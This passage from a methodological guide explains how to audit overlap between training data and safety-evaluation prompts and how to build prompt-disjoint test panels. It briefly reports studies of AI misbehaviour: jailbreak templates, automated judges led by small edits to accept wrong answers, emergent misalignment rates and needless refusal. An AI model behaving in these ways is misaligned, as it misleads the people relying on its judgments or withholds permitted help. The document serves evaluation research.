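| StrongREJECT and the SORRY-Bench pool | 1 | 2 |
| Benign-500 and either of the other test sets | 2 | None in either pair |

The result for the six training–test pairs supports the claim that no test prompt appeared verbatim in training. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not rule out near-duplicates.

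The direction and gate sets share 88 prompts, more than half of the direction's 170. All 88 are among the 720 prompts used to train the gate, and none is among the 180 used to set its threshold. This overlap does not put test prompts into training, so it is no reason to distrust the final scores. It would matter if someone claimed that the direction and the gate came from independent samples, or tested the gate on the direction's prompts.

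StrongREJECT and the SORRY-Bench pool share two prompts, which affects a different claim. Together the sets contain 723 prompts, of which at most 721 are distinct. So small an overlap hardly affects the evidence.

A table of this kind cannot show reuse within one set. Zhang and colleagues used all 170 prompts in the direction set to form the initial direction. They then used 32 of them to refine it and the other 138 to choose the strength of the edit for two of their three models, so they do not call those 138 fully held out. An auditor who compared only files would miss this reuse, but could find it in a manifest that lists every use of each prompt.

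### Overlap by design

Some overlap is intentional. SafeWebWorld has training, development and test splits of 30,000, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, and its audit found no overlap between them. The only matches were the 300 test examples that *Beyond Plausible Prediction* declares as a subset and uses to test commercial models.

Declaring an overlap beforehand gives the auditor an expected number to check. If only 299 of the 300 examples had matched, one might have been changed or replaced. Without a declaration, the auditor would have to find out whether someone had drawn the panel from the wrong file. A missing declaration can also cause a false alarm, as in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, where an audit failed over matching prompts that were identical by design.

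Even with a declaration, results on the 300 examples do not count as a second sample alongside the 3,000-example test.

### Testing the audit with planted matches

An audit may report no overlap only because it is broken. One way to check is to plant known matches in copies of the files and see whether the audit finds them.

Bhatnagar and Marla ran the old and repaired versions of their overlap audit on three test cases. The repaired version gave the expected result in all three, and the old version in none. The researchers wrote the cases in response to defects they had already found, so these figures do not estimate how often either version would fail in practice.

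The three cases also don't test for false alarms. They came from a suite of 15 cases for four components. Five of the 15 were clean controls, and the old components handled all five correctly. The old overlap audit failed all three of its cases, so none of them can have been a clean control, and an audit that flagged every prompt could also have passed them. The full run provides some reassurance about false alarms, because the repaired audit compared 100,000 training records with 1,280 evaluation cases and flagged none.

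A basic set of tests for a prompt audit could include these cases:

| Planted case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of a test prompt in a training file | Match |
| Copy with different capitals and spacing | Match |
| Copy stored in another file format | Match |
| Copy in the last row of the largest file | Match |
| New prompt on the same topic as a test prompt | No match |
| Empty or missing training file | Error |

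The copy in the last row tests whether the program reads the whole file. The empty file tests whether the program treats an empty list as an error. No prompt can match an empty list, so a mistyped file name could otherwise make a contaminated panel appear clean. The repaired audit in *Arya Forge* rejects empty or missing training data for this reason.

Because exact matching follows fixed rules, one or two planted copies for each kind of difference are usually enough. Planting a thousand exact copies would not test whether the audit detects a copy with a curly apostrophe.

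### What a sample can rule out

Sometimes an auditor checks only part of a set. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared ways of choosing among several programs that a model had written for the same task, including one that used the public tests supplied with each task. The overlap audit covered 50 of the benchmark's 1,055 tasks, and Hu acknowledges that it does not prove the rest are free of overlap.

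Suppose an audit of n randomly chosen items finds no overlap. If a share p of all items overlapped, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 items the limit is 5.8%, close to the 6% given by the quick approximation 3/n. Adjusting for the benchmark's size of only 1,055 tasks lowers the limit to 5.6%, or 59 tasks. Dozens of tasks could therefore overlap even if a sample of 50 shows no overlap.

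Stronger claims require much larger samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 11 of the 1,055 tasks (about 1%) overlap, the auditor would need to check about 250. To be equally confident that none overlap, she would need to check 1,003. A computer can compare fingerprints for the whole set almost instantly, so sampling makes sense mainly when a person has to judge each item.

The calculation assumes a random sample, and the first 50 rows of a file usually aren't one. It also assumes that the audit finds every match in the sample. If it finds only half of them, the upper limit for 50 items doubles to about 12%.

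Sampling both sets finds far fewer matches than sampling only one. Suppose 100 test prompts each appear once in the training data, and an auditor compares a random tenth of the test set with a random tenth of the training set. There is only a 1% chance that both copies of a given prompt are in the samples, so she should expect to find one of the 100 matches and has about a 37% chance of finding none.

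### When records are missing

An audit can find overlap, find no overlap, or lack the records needed to check. A table of results should distinguish the last two, because a missing record leaves the overlap unknown. The persona-subspace study uses a similar rule for its numerical results, where "none" means that the record contains no value, not that the value was zero.

Zhang and colleagues make this distinction for a separate set of data that they used to train and test probes. They drew it from nine sources, none of which had supplied their test sets, but they did not compare the text itself. Using different sources makes overlap less likely but does not rule it out, since datasets with different names can share prompts, as StrongREJECT and AdvBench do. An overlap table should list this set as "not checked".

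An auditor can still calculate limits on the overlap from incomplete logs. Suppose records survive for 45 of the 60 different prompts in an old pilot, and 3 of the 45 are also in a new panel of 100. Any number of the other 15 could be in the panel too, so the overlap is between 3 and 18 prompts. If the 15 were missing at random, the best estimate would be 4. But logs often go missing for a reason, such as a run crashing or someone deleting the results of a failed experiment, and the prompts in those runs may differ from the rest.

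## Matching prompts whose wording differs

Two prompts share a fingerprint only if their canonical forms are identical, so an exact search can miss a repeated request if a single word has changed. An auditor needs a looser rule to find edited, wrapped or translated copies. Every looser rule also matches some prompts whose requests differ, and the choice of rule largely determines which errors occur in the audit.

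### Counting shared runs of words

The smallest step beyond exact matching is to check whether the whole of one prompt appears inside another text. This finds a request inside a jailbreak template, but one changed word still defeats it. Word n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, allow for small changes. "How do I remove a stuck bicycle pedal" has eight words and therefore six 3-grams, from "how do I" to "stuck bicycle pedal". The auditor lists the n-grams of two texts, A and B, and calculates one of two scores:

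containment of A in B = shared n-grams / n-grams in A

Jaccard similarity = shared n-grams / distinct n-grams in A and B together

Containment measures how much of one prompt appears in another text, while Jaccard similarity measures how similar the two texts are overall. The table compares the pedal question with three other texts.

| Compared with | Shared 3-grams | Containment | Jaccard similarity |
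|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I remove a stuck bicycle wheel" | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| "What is the way to get a jammed pedal off a bike" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 100-word message that includes the pedal question word for word | 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/98 = 0.06 |

The wheel question makes a different request from the original pedal question but scores high. The paraphrase about the jammed pedal makes the same request but scores zero, so no threshold can accept it and reject the wheel question. Matching shorter runs of words doesn't help. Even if we compare single words, the original shares 7 of 9 distinct words with the wheel question and only 2 of 17 with its paraphrase.

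The last row shows why the choice of score matters for safety prompts. Jaccard similarity suits prompts of similar length, but it misses a request surrounded by a long template, which containment finds.

Common thresholds are 0.5 to 0.8 for containment and 0.7 or 0.8 for Jaccard similarity. The audit in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* used a containment threshold of 0.7 and matched roughly 1,200 Russian prompt-injection items (27.1% of the test) to training text. Only 200 of these were word-for-word copies with real content, so an exact search would have missed most of the overlap.

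Calculating Jaccard similarity for every pair is slow when a training set has millions of prompts, so auditors often estimate it with MinHash. A program applies, say, 128 hash functions to every n-gram in a text and keeps the smallest value from each function. The chance that two texts have the same smallest value under one function equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of functions on which they agree estimates that similarity. For the pedal and wheel questions, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.04, so an audit with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the pair only about two times in three, depending on which hash functions were chosen.

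### How long the runs should be

Very short runs match almost everything. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* first screened its training data with runs of four characters, which removed 92% to 96% of the candidate rows, probably because four-character fragments of common words and endings appear in nearly any text of reasonable length. It then switched to word 3-grams.

Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss more edited copies. A prompt of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, and changing one word can break up to n of them. A 15-word prompt has 13 3-grams. Changing the middle word leaves 10 of them intact, so containment is 0.77. The same prompt has eight 8-grams, all of which include the middle word, so containment falls to zero.

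A prompt with fewer than n words has no n-grams. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training models to use the command line, flags a task if it shares any run of 13 tokens (words or word fragments) with a benchmark task. That works for long task descriptions, but many harmful requests are shorter than 13 tokens. For these, the auditor has to use shorter runs or go back to exact matching.

A rule that counts tokens also covers different amounts of text in different languages. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, found that one widely used tokenizer splits an Arabic word into 4.17 tokens on average, compared with 1.86 for the Jais 3 tokenizer. An 8-token run therefore covers fewer than two Arabic words with the first tokenizer and more than four with the second. The same 8-token threshold could flag common phrases in one audit and only substantial copying in another.

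### The 8-gram rule and its successors

Much current practice goes back to *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its rule compares prompts with prompts and ignores the responses. A token in a test prompt counts as covered if it lies in an 8-gram that also occurs in the training prompt, and the two prompts match if

covered tokens / tokens in the test prompt > 0.5

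The developers removed matching examples from their training data. Removing overlap with their safety tests shrank WildChat's GPT-4 conversations by 5.4%, and two collections of safety training data, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, by 1.1% and 0.7%. Comparing prompts alone suits refusal tests, which usually have no set answer to compare.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same rule to remove test prompts instead of training data. The rule and an exact check for prompts too short to contain an 8-gram together removed 194 of about 6,500 prompts. The paper reports that the rule made errors on some short prompts, matching harmful requests to harmless ones.

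For example, "What is the best way to remove a stuck pedal" has ten words, and the first nine also begin the same question about a wheel. Those nine words contain two shared 8-grams, which cover 90% of the prompt. The only uncovered word is the one that distinguishes the two requests, and in a safety test that word may be what makes a request harmful. The researchers kept the rule anyway because they had fixed it before collecting their data, which at least prevented them from choosing exclusions to suit the results.

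Later tools try to give such words more weight. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Decon, a newer tool from the same institute, which weights each n-gram by its rarity. The score is roughly

total weight of shared n-grams / total weight of all n-grams in the test item

Suppose the six 3-grams in the original pedal question have weights of 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and "stuck bicycle pedal" has the weight of 5. The wheel question shares every 3-gram except that one, so its score is 9/14, or 0.64, compared with 0.83 without weights. Weighting would remove the false match at a threshold of 0.8, which *Jais 3* uses for this kind of score.

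Decon also requires short items to match more closely than long ones. This reduces false matches like the one above, but makes Decon more likely to miss a lightly edited copy of a one-sentence request. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, uses Decon with 8-token runs instead of the default 5, so a match needs a longer overlap. It warns that the scan will not find a paraphrased or translated test item.

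Other projects match prompts more loosely. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating training data, uses the Tülu software with 5-grams and a threshold of 0.3. These settings catch copies with more changes but also produce more accidental matches.

### Stock phrases and one-sign differences

Even a long run of matching words can be a stock phrase. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter for requests that combine text and images. The researchers searched the filter's training data for runs of 13 tokens that also occur in any of 17 evaluation datasets. In the WildGuardTest answers, 439 of 1,709 items had a match, but only 9 were exact copies. The researchers attribute these matches to standard refusal phrases that many language models use, and treat the matches as candidates for inspection, not as a contamination rate.

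Matching only the requests avoids most of this problem. The same search flagged 54 of the 1,699 requests in WildGuardTest. But requests can also contain stock text, such as a jailbreak template or an instruction to answer in a certain format. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes removing text that recurs throughout a dataset before comparing prompts. For a jailbreak test, it makes sense to compare the plain request and the template separately, because exposure to either could affect the result.

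Identical text can also belong to different test items. He and colleagues found 118 items in their own test set whose question also appeared in training, but these were generic questions paired with different images or safety rules. No complete item appeared in both training and test.

In *CROP*, a paper on training a small model with guidance from a larger one, Li, He and Du (2026) checked 49,782 training texts against four mathematics tests. They searched for exact matches, then used runs of three tokens to find near-duplicates. They read each candidate themselves because many different problems follow the same template and can have nearly the same wording.

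Li and colleagues found seven MATH-500 problems that exactly matched training prompts. An eighth problem contained the equation z⁴ + z² + 1 = 0, while the training version had z⁴ − z² + 1 = 0. Changing the sign changes the solutions, so these are different problems. They still excluded the eighth problem along with the seven exact matches, and reported scores on the other 492. They found no overlap with the other three tests.

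That is a sensible choice when it removes one problem in 500. It would do more harm in a test of over-refusal, where many harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful ones. Removing every prompt that differs from a training prompt by one word could remove the cases that show whether a model can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

### Comparing meaning

To find a paraphrase such as the jammed-pedal question, an auditor can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, that reflects its meaning. The usual score for two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity,

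(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A good model should place "stuck bicycle pedal" close to "jammed pedal off a bike", even though they share few words. It will probably place the wheel question nearby as well, since all three concern bicycle repair. Embedding similarity therefore finds many candidates that word counts miss, but a high score often means only that two prompts share a topic.

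The training data for *CROP* includes a problem about an estate in which the cook inherits $500, along with a paraphrase that has the same answer. A third version is identical to the paraphrase except that the cook inherits $600, which changes the answer. By almost any measure of similarity, the paraphrase would be closer to the $600 version than to the original.

For this reason, auditors usually have a person or another model review the candidates. The procedure in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* combines word matching, embeddings and review:

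1. It divides each training prompt and test question into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of English, and takes the highest cosine similarity between any two pieces. This prevents a long template from hiding a short request.
2. It calculates the containment of each test question in the training prompt, using runs of 8 and 13 words.
3. For each test question, it keeps the 20 training prompts with the highest combined score, plus the top two on each separate measure.
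4. It sends a pair to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or containment is at least 0.5.
5. It removes the training example if the judge classifies the match as contamination and rates it at or above a set severity.

The thresholds in step 4 can be fairly low because they only determine which pairs go to the judge, which can reject false matches but can't recover pairs it never receives. The judge sees at most 8,000 characters of each text, taken from the beginning and the end, so it could miss a request in the middle of a very long prompt. A threshold of 0.75 applies only to the embedding model in use, because another model may give the same pair a quite different score.

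*daVinci-Prover* (2026), a paper on a system that writes mathematical proofs, leaves approximate matches to human reviewers. It confirms an exact match automatically only if the text is long enough to be distinctive, which for problems in ordinary language means at least 12 tokens with real content. With a similar minimum for safety prompts, many short requests would need human review. Reviewers could manage this for a panel of a few hundred prompts, but not for millions of training examples.

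### Following prompts back to their source

All these methods compare texts, so a large enough change in wording can defeat them. Recording where each prompt came from avoids this problem. Two prompts match if the manifest lists the same family or upstream item for both, whatever their wording, so the auditor doesn't need a similarity threshold.

The word search matched only about three items (0.07%) in the English translation of the Russian prompt-injection test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. With an identifier for each original item, the audit would have found the same overlap in both languages. Multilingual embeddings might also have found many of the translations, while missing some and wrongly matching other prompts.

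The developers had some of the necessary records. For each training row they made by disguising another row's text, a metadata field gives the source. An auditor could use that field to trace a disguised row back to a test item.

Records can also show how far an exclusion should extend. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* removes every prompt that uses a given human-written jailbreak template if any prompt using that template matches the training data. This removed 18 of 114 templates and another 46 prompts that the text search had not flagged. When a test item matches part of a training example, *daVinci-Prover* removes the whole example and any copies derived from it. He et al. used source records before dividing their data, grouping all requests, answers and image crops from the same source so that versions of one item could not end up in both training and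 test.

Records of which prompts were derived from others miss any link that nobody recorded, including cases where two people independently wrote the same request. They can also link prompts that no longer ask for the same thing. The $500 and $600 versions of the estate problem have a common source, as do a harmful request and the harmless rewrite that researchers made from it. Such prompts belong in one family when the claim is about new topics, but a test of whether a model can distinguish them may need both.

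### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

Thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.8 are mostly conventions, and they are a poor guide to how often a rule is wrong on a particular set of prompts. To measure the error rate, an auditor needs pairs of prompts that people have labelled as the same request or different requests. The labellers need a definition of "the same request" before they start. For example, two prompts could count as the same request if a full answer to one would also answer the other. Ideally, two people label each pair without seeing its similarity score.

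The sample should include pairs with low scores. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, shows what an auditor can learn from the flagged items alone. The researchers read all 73 test items that their search had flagged:

- 26 were legal boilerplate, such as the name of a statute.
- 23 were past exam questions that had reached the training data through revision websites.
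- 19 overlapped with other datasets.
- 5 were coincidences involving well-known works or cultural facts.

If the exam questions count as real overlap, 42 of the 73 flags were right, so the rule's precision was 58%. Its recall, the share of all real matches that it flagged, is unknown because nobody read the items it had not flagged.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 test prompts and finds the most similar training prompt for each. She labels every pair with a high similarity score and a random sample of the rest.

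| Similarity score | Pairs | Pairs labelled | Same request | Estimated matches in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 60 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 140 | 70 | 21 | 42 |
| Below 0.5 | 800 | 100 | 2 | 16 |

The estimated total is 106 matches. A threshold of 0.75 flags 60 pairs, of which 48 are true matches, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 48/106, or 45%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags 200 pairs, of which about 90 are true matches, so precision falls to 45% and recall rises to 85%.

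The recall figures are uncertain. A sample of 100 pairs from the lowest band contained 2 matches, so the true match rate in that band could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, which means between 2 and 56 missed matches. Recall at the lower threshold could therefore be from 62% to 98%, before allowing for uncertainty in the middle band. Labelling more low-scoring pairs would narrow this range much more than labelling more high-scoring ones.

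The better threshold depends on what happens to the flagged pairs. If a person will review them, the lower one is probably worth the extra reading. If a program deletes them, false matches matter more. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* dropped a stricter near-match rule because the rule removed too many harmless examples that had been paired with harmful ones on the same topic.

If the auditor compares many thresholds, she should choose one using half of the labelled pairs and report its precision and recall on the other half. If she uses the same pairs for both, the error rates will look lower than they really are, as happens when model settings are chosen and tested on the same data.

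The labelled sample can also miss paraphrases, because it contains only the most similar training prompt for each test prompt. If the search ranks an unrelated prompt above a real paraphrase, the labellers never see the paraphrase. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by planting known paraphrases in a copy of the training data, but she needs dozens of them for a useful estimate. If the search finds 40 of 50, its estimated recall on prompts like these is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

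The planted cases should resemble the changes the auditor expects. In a test of its own search, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports containment of 1 for unchanged test rows and at least 0.7 for rows with a fifth of their text cut off. The test shows that the search can find exact and shortened copies, but it doesn't measure how often the search would miss reworded ones.

A report can also give overlap at two levels of strictness. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) distinguishes "possible" overlap, where a test item shares any n-gram with the training data, from "likely" overlap, where at least 80% of the tokens in both the question and the reference answer overlap. A refusal test usually has no reference answer, so the stricter level would have to use the prompt alone. If the two figures differ widely, the result depends heavily on the threshold, and the pairs that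 meet only the looser standard are the ones to read by hand.

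## Building a prompt-disjoint panel

A group can avoid most overlap by deciding what each prompt is for before anyone uses it. The role that needs most protection is confirmation, in which the group tests a claim it has already fixed on prompts that share nothing with earlier work under a stated matching rule. The protocol has six steps:

1. Group the prompts into families, so that every paraphrase, translation and wrapped version of a request has the same family identifier.
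2. Give each family one role, such as fitting, selection, exploratory diagnostics or confirmation.
3. Compare the confirmation families with every earlier manifest, and move any that match into another role.
4. Freeze the prompts, the judge and the analysis.
5. Run the confirmation panel once.
6. Record the run in the manifest, because the panel now has an exposure.

The group has to put paraphrases of the same request together before assigning prompts to roles. If it looked for paraphrases later, it would find versions of the same request in several roles and have to discard some. The group audits the panel before freezing it because the audit can lead to changes.

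Suppose the group with the 200-prompt file wants to test a new intervention. All its old prompts have some exposure, so it writes new requests that form 320 families and assigns them as follows.

| Role | Families | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 90 | Training the model or a probe |
| Selection | 60 | Comparing settings and choosing one |
| Exploratory diagnostics | 50 | Reading failures and trying out measurements |
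| Preflight | 20 | Checking that the software and the judge work |
| Confirmation | 100 | One run after the freeze |

A prompt family can be moved from the confirmation panel to any other role, but it can't be moved back, because researchers can't forget what they saw in the model's answers. They could use the old 200 prompts for much of the fitting and exploration, which would leave more new families for confirmation.

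### Assigning roles with a salted hash

The group could assign roles by a random draw, but it would then have to keep the resulting list and consult it whenever someone added prompts or brought in another dataset. With a hash, anyone can work out a family's role from the family itself. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, used a hash to split three public datasets for a study of whether a response's similarity to known safe responses shows that it is safe. A split of this kind can work in three steps:

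1. Put the prompt in canonical form and join it to a salt, which is a fixed string of text.
2. Hash the result and convert the hash to a number between 0 and 1.
3. Assign the prompt to training if the number is below 0.70, to validation if it is from 0.70 to 0.85, and to testing if it is higher.

The same prompt and salt always give the same number, so all the responses to one prompt have the same role, even if the prompt occurs in two datasets. Adding prompts doesn't change the roles of existing ones.

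Changing the salt produces an unrelated split, so the group should fix it before seeing any results. A researcher who tried twenty salts and reported the most favourable result would be selecting on the test prompts. Kadadekar froze the main salt and tried two others with one of the study's four embedding models, and the methods ranked in broadly the same order. A later study that used a new salt on the same files would move about 70% of the old test prompts into training. Anyone who reuses a file should keep its salt or exclude the old test prompts from training.

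The shares are approximate. Kadadekar's main test sets contain 15% to 16% of the responses in each dataset, which is close enough when there are thousands. With 200 families, a 15% share means 30 on average, but the actual number could easily be from 20 to 40. A group with a small file can get exact numbers by sorting the families by hash and cutting the list at fixed positions. Adding a family later could then move another into a different role, so the group should record the roles in the manifest and assign any additions separately.

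Kadadekar hashed the text of each prompt. This puts exact copies in the same split, but a paraphrase gets an unrelated hash. If "What's a good name for a cat?" is in the test set, "Suggest a name for a cat" has a 70% chance of being in the training set. If a test prompt has three paraphrases, there is a 97% chance that at least one is in the training set.

Where a prompt has paraphrases, the group should hash the family identifier instead of the text, so that every version gets the same role. The identifier must stay the same when someone edits a prompt, so the upstream item's number is a better choice than the wording. For prompts with images, the identifier must also cover the image, because different questions can use the same image. If two families with different roles later turn out to be one, the merged family should not stay in the confirmation panel.

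### Text, family, source and kind of request

"Prompt-disjoint" can describe several degrees of separation, and a paper should state which one it means.

| Level | What the two panels don't share | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A prompt with the same canonical form | Paraphrases of one request |
| Family | Versions of one original request | Similar requests from the same dataset |
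| Source | A dataset or project | Requests about the same subject |
| Kind of request | A subject or category of harm | Language, length and style |

The levels don't form a strict ladder, because panels from different sources can still share the text of a prompt.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) proposes a patch, a small change to a model's weights that restores safety after fine-tuning has weakened it. Han and Takahashi split each of 15 public benchmarks about 60:40, with the larger part available for constructing the patch and the smaller part for testing it. Across eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family, the main version of the patch raised the average safety score on the test prompts by 8.5 points. Because this split separates prompts by text but draws both parts from the same benchmarks, it does not test whether the gain extends to prompts from other benchmarks.

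Han and Takahashi call this within-suite generalization, because both parts of each benchmark come from the same pool. A random 60:40 split of AdvBench, for example, would put about 14 of its 24 bomb-making requests in the fitting part and 10 in the test part, and the two parts could still have no text in common. The result is good evidence about new prompts from familiar benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about a benchmark that contributed nothing to the patch.

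The main patch drew on 14 of the 15 benchmarks. To test on unfamiliar benchmarks, the researchers could leave out one at a time, build a patch from the rest and test it on the one left out. This would take little extra computing time, because building a patch for the smaller models takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card, and each model would still answer each test prompt only once. Five of the benchmarks come from one project, CyberSecEval, so a stricter version would leave out all five together.

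Fitting and testing a method on prompts from the same source doesn't always make it look better. The patch depends on a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and the harmless ones came from the same benchmarks that measured needless refusal and general ability. Han and Takahashi replaced them with Alpaca instructions for two models that had done poorly. On needless refusal, one model went from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 1.2, and the other from a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 4.5. This suggests that the shared benchmarks had made the patch look worse, but they picked these two models because of poor results on the same test prompts, so some of the recovery could be luck.

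Kadadekar compares performance within and across datasets using AUC, which here is the chance that a method scores a random safe response above a random unsafe one (0.5 is guessing). The main method that used both safe and unsafe examples had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.79 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and 0.53 to 0.70 when they came from different datasets with no exact prompts in common. New prompts may explain only part of the drop, because humans labelled two of the datasets and a panel of language models labelled the third.

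The same study shows that two sets of prompts can be similar even when they have no prompts in common. A classifier given only the prompts, without the responses it was supposed to judge, had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of labelled responses. Some kinds of prompt get unsafe responses more often than others, and those kinds occurred on both sides of the split. When Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, the AUC fell to 0.52–0.55 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A classifier can therefore do well on new prompts without learning anything about responses, and a stricter text match would not reveal the problem.

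### A split by family

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges from a conversation whether the speaker is probably under 18, so that a chatbot can apply suitable safeguards. The researchers generated 8,328 Chinese dialogues and split them by family into 5,830 for training, 833 for validation and 1,665 for testing.

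Dialogues based on the same request for personal advice form one family. The researchers grouped dialogues about schoolwork by subject and chapter, and then by subject alone. The test set shares no family of either kind with the training or validation data. For schoolwork, this nearly separates the data by kind of request, because each subject must fall entirely on one side of the split.

The researchers used the validation dialogues to choose among revisions of the system's instructions. Averaged over three runs, the chosen revisions raised F1 by 4.5 points on the validation set but only 2.3 points on the test set. This difference could come from using the same validation dialogues for every choice, from the new families, or from how the dialogues reveal the speaker's stage of life, which is stated explicitly in the training and validation sets but only hinted at in the test set. The results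 can't show how much each factor contributed.

Two more panels would help separate these effects, one with explicit dialogues from new families and one with hint-only dialogues from familiar families. To measure the effect of family-level separation, a group should change the families and keep everything else as similar as possible.

To test claims about new kinds of request, a group can hold out whole categories of harm. The number of categories then limits the evidence more than the number of prompts does. Holding out two of BeaverTails' 14 categories would provide hundreds of unfamiliar prompts but only two examples of how the method handles an unfamiliar category. Holding out each of the 14 in turn, and refitting the method each time, would make better use of the data.

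### From a failed prediction to a confirmation panel

Roles matter most when a project goes through several rounds. Liu (2026), in *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, studied whether a small edit to a wrong answer can lead an automated judge to accept it. The project's panels had different roles:

| Stage | Questions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | 54 | Establish that the error can happen |
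| Comparison | 200 new | Test whether it recurs on new questions |
| Diagnosis | 28 from the comparison | Look for a reason why it did not |
| Confirmation | 200 new | Test that reason |

The comparison found no significant effect. Liu then noticed that the comparison had arranged the fields of each request in a different order from the earlier work, and tried both orders on 28 of the same questions. The edit seemed to work under only one order. Because this diagnosis and its evidence had come from the same questions, Liu labelled it exploratory, left the failed comparison in the paper and prepared another 200 questions.

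Before using these questions, Liu audited them against 91 earlier inventory and request files. The audit excluded any question that already appeared in those files, shared an identifier or source passage with them, or had specified overlaps in source text. The panel contains at most one question from any passage, so its 200 questions come from 200 different passages. On this panel, the edit's effect on one judge's rate of accepting wrong answers was 25 points larger under one order than under the other (95% confidence interval: 19 to 31 points). This is much stronger evidence than the 28 reused questions could provide.

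The panel is new to the research project, but its questions come from two public benchmarks, DROP and GSM8K, so the judges may have seen them in training. Liu did not check for this. A manifest should record separately whether a panel is new to the project and whether it is new to the models.

### Freezing, running and recording

A freeze should cover everything that could change the result: the prompts, model version, judge and its instructions, pass marks, statistical tests, and rules for missing answers. If the group freezes only the prompts, it can still choose a favourable judge after seeing the responses.

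The freeze should follow a technical test on other prompts, because a formatting error could otherwise spoil the only run. Liu used 20 preflight questions for this. Any setup that failed preflight would have been dropped from confirmation but still counted in the correction for multiple tests, so dropping it couldn't have made it easier for the remaining setups to reach significance.

Liu also set minimum scores on simple control questions, such as 190 correct judgments out of 200 on answers that were plainly right or wrong. A setup that fell short could be disqualified entirely, but the scores could not be used to remove individual questions, because that would have been a form of selection.

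A panel that is run only once can still collect more than one response per prompt. Liu sent some requests twice and decided beforehand which copy would count in the main analysis. In one condition, the judge accepted 52 of 200 wrong answers on the main copies and 48 on the duplicates, and its verdict changed on 16 questions. Without that rule, a researcher could have reported whichever set looked better.

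The group also needs a rule for failed requests. Liu did not resend the six of 10,320 requests that ended without a known answer. Four of them affected the main comparison for a second judge, GPT-6 Sol, which had made no errors on the complete cases. Liu recalculated the effect with the missing verdicts at their most and least favourable values, which put it between −0.5 and +1.5 points on this panel. For a refusal test with two missing answers out of 100, the group could report the refusal rate twice, once counting both as refusals and once counting both as compliance.

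If the result is disappointing, the group can't adjust the system and then count a second run on the same panel as confirmation. It can reuse the prompts for exploration, but it needs a new panel for its next claim, because the reusable holdout method would require far more prompts than most safety groups have. If the group finds a programming error after the run, it should report both the original and corrected results and say when it found the error.

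The manifest entry for the run should include the claim, the date, the versions of the model and judge, and who saw the individual answers. It should also mention any smaller panel drawn from the same prompts. In the minor-detection study, for example, 50 people labelled 40 dialogues from the test set. The researchers state where the 40 came from, so a reader can tell they are not an additional sample.

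### The cost in sample size

Stricter separation usually leaves fewer prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the filter for subjects in the training data reduced the panel from 75 distinct questions to 52. For a rate p measured on n questions, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 25%, cutting the set from 75 questions to 52 widens the margin of error from about ±10 percentage points to ±12. This small loss of precision is worth accepting to test the model on subjects outside its training data. To end up with 75 questions after removing the same share, the researcher would have needed to start with about 108.

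The filter also changes what the rate measures. If misaligned answers are more common on the subjects of the training data, the rate on the remaining questions will be lower, even if the model hasn't changed. The paper should therefore describe the result as a rate on other subjects and shouldn't treat the difference from the full panel's rate as an effect of exposure.

Splitting a small file into several roles can reduce precision much more. A 70/15/15 split of 200 families leaves about 30 for testing, which gives a margin of error of ±15 points at a measured rate of 25%. These proportions suit Kadadekar's large datasets but not a file of this size. A group that needs few prompts for fitting should put a larger share into confirmation, or use public prompts for fitting and keep its own for the final test.

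A panel that can be used only once has to be large enough to give a true claim a good chance of passing. Suppose a system truly refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the group wants to show that it refuses more than 80%, with at most a 5% chance of passing if the true rate is only 80%. With 100 prompts, the system needs 87 refusals and has an 88% chance of getting them. With 50 prompts, it needs 45 and has a 62% chance. A group with only one claim to test should usually keep its 100 prompts together rather than split them into two panels to get a second chance, because the first panel would fail more than a third of the time even though the claim was true.

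### New prompts and old scores

A fresh panel makes it harder to compare results with earlier work. Betley and colleagues, whose research the persona-subspace study builds on, found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. If two laboratories had each reported one of these figures, a reader might have concluded that one model was three times as misaligned as the other. The persona-subspace study avoids this by comparing each result with a control measured on the same questions, and never directly with rates from a different set.

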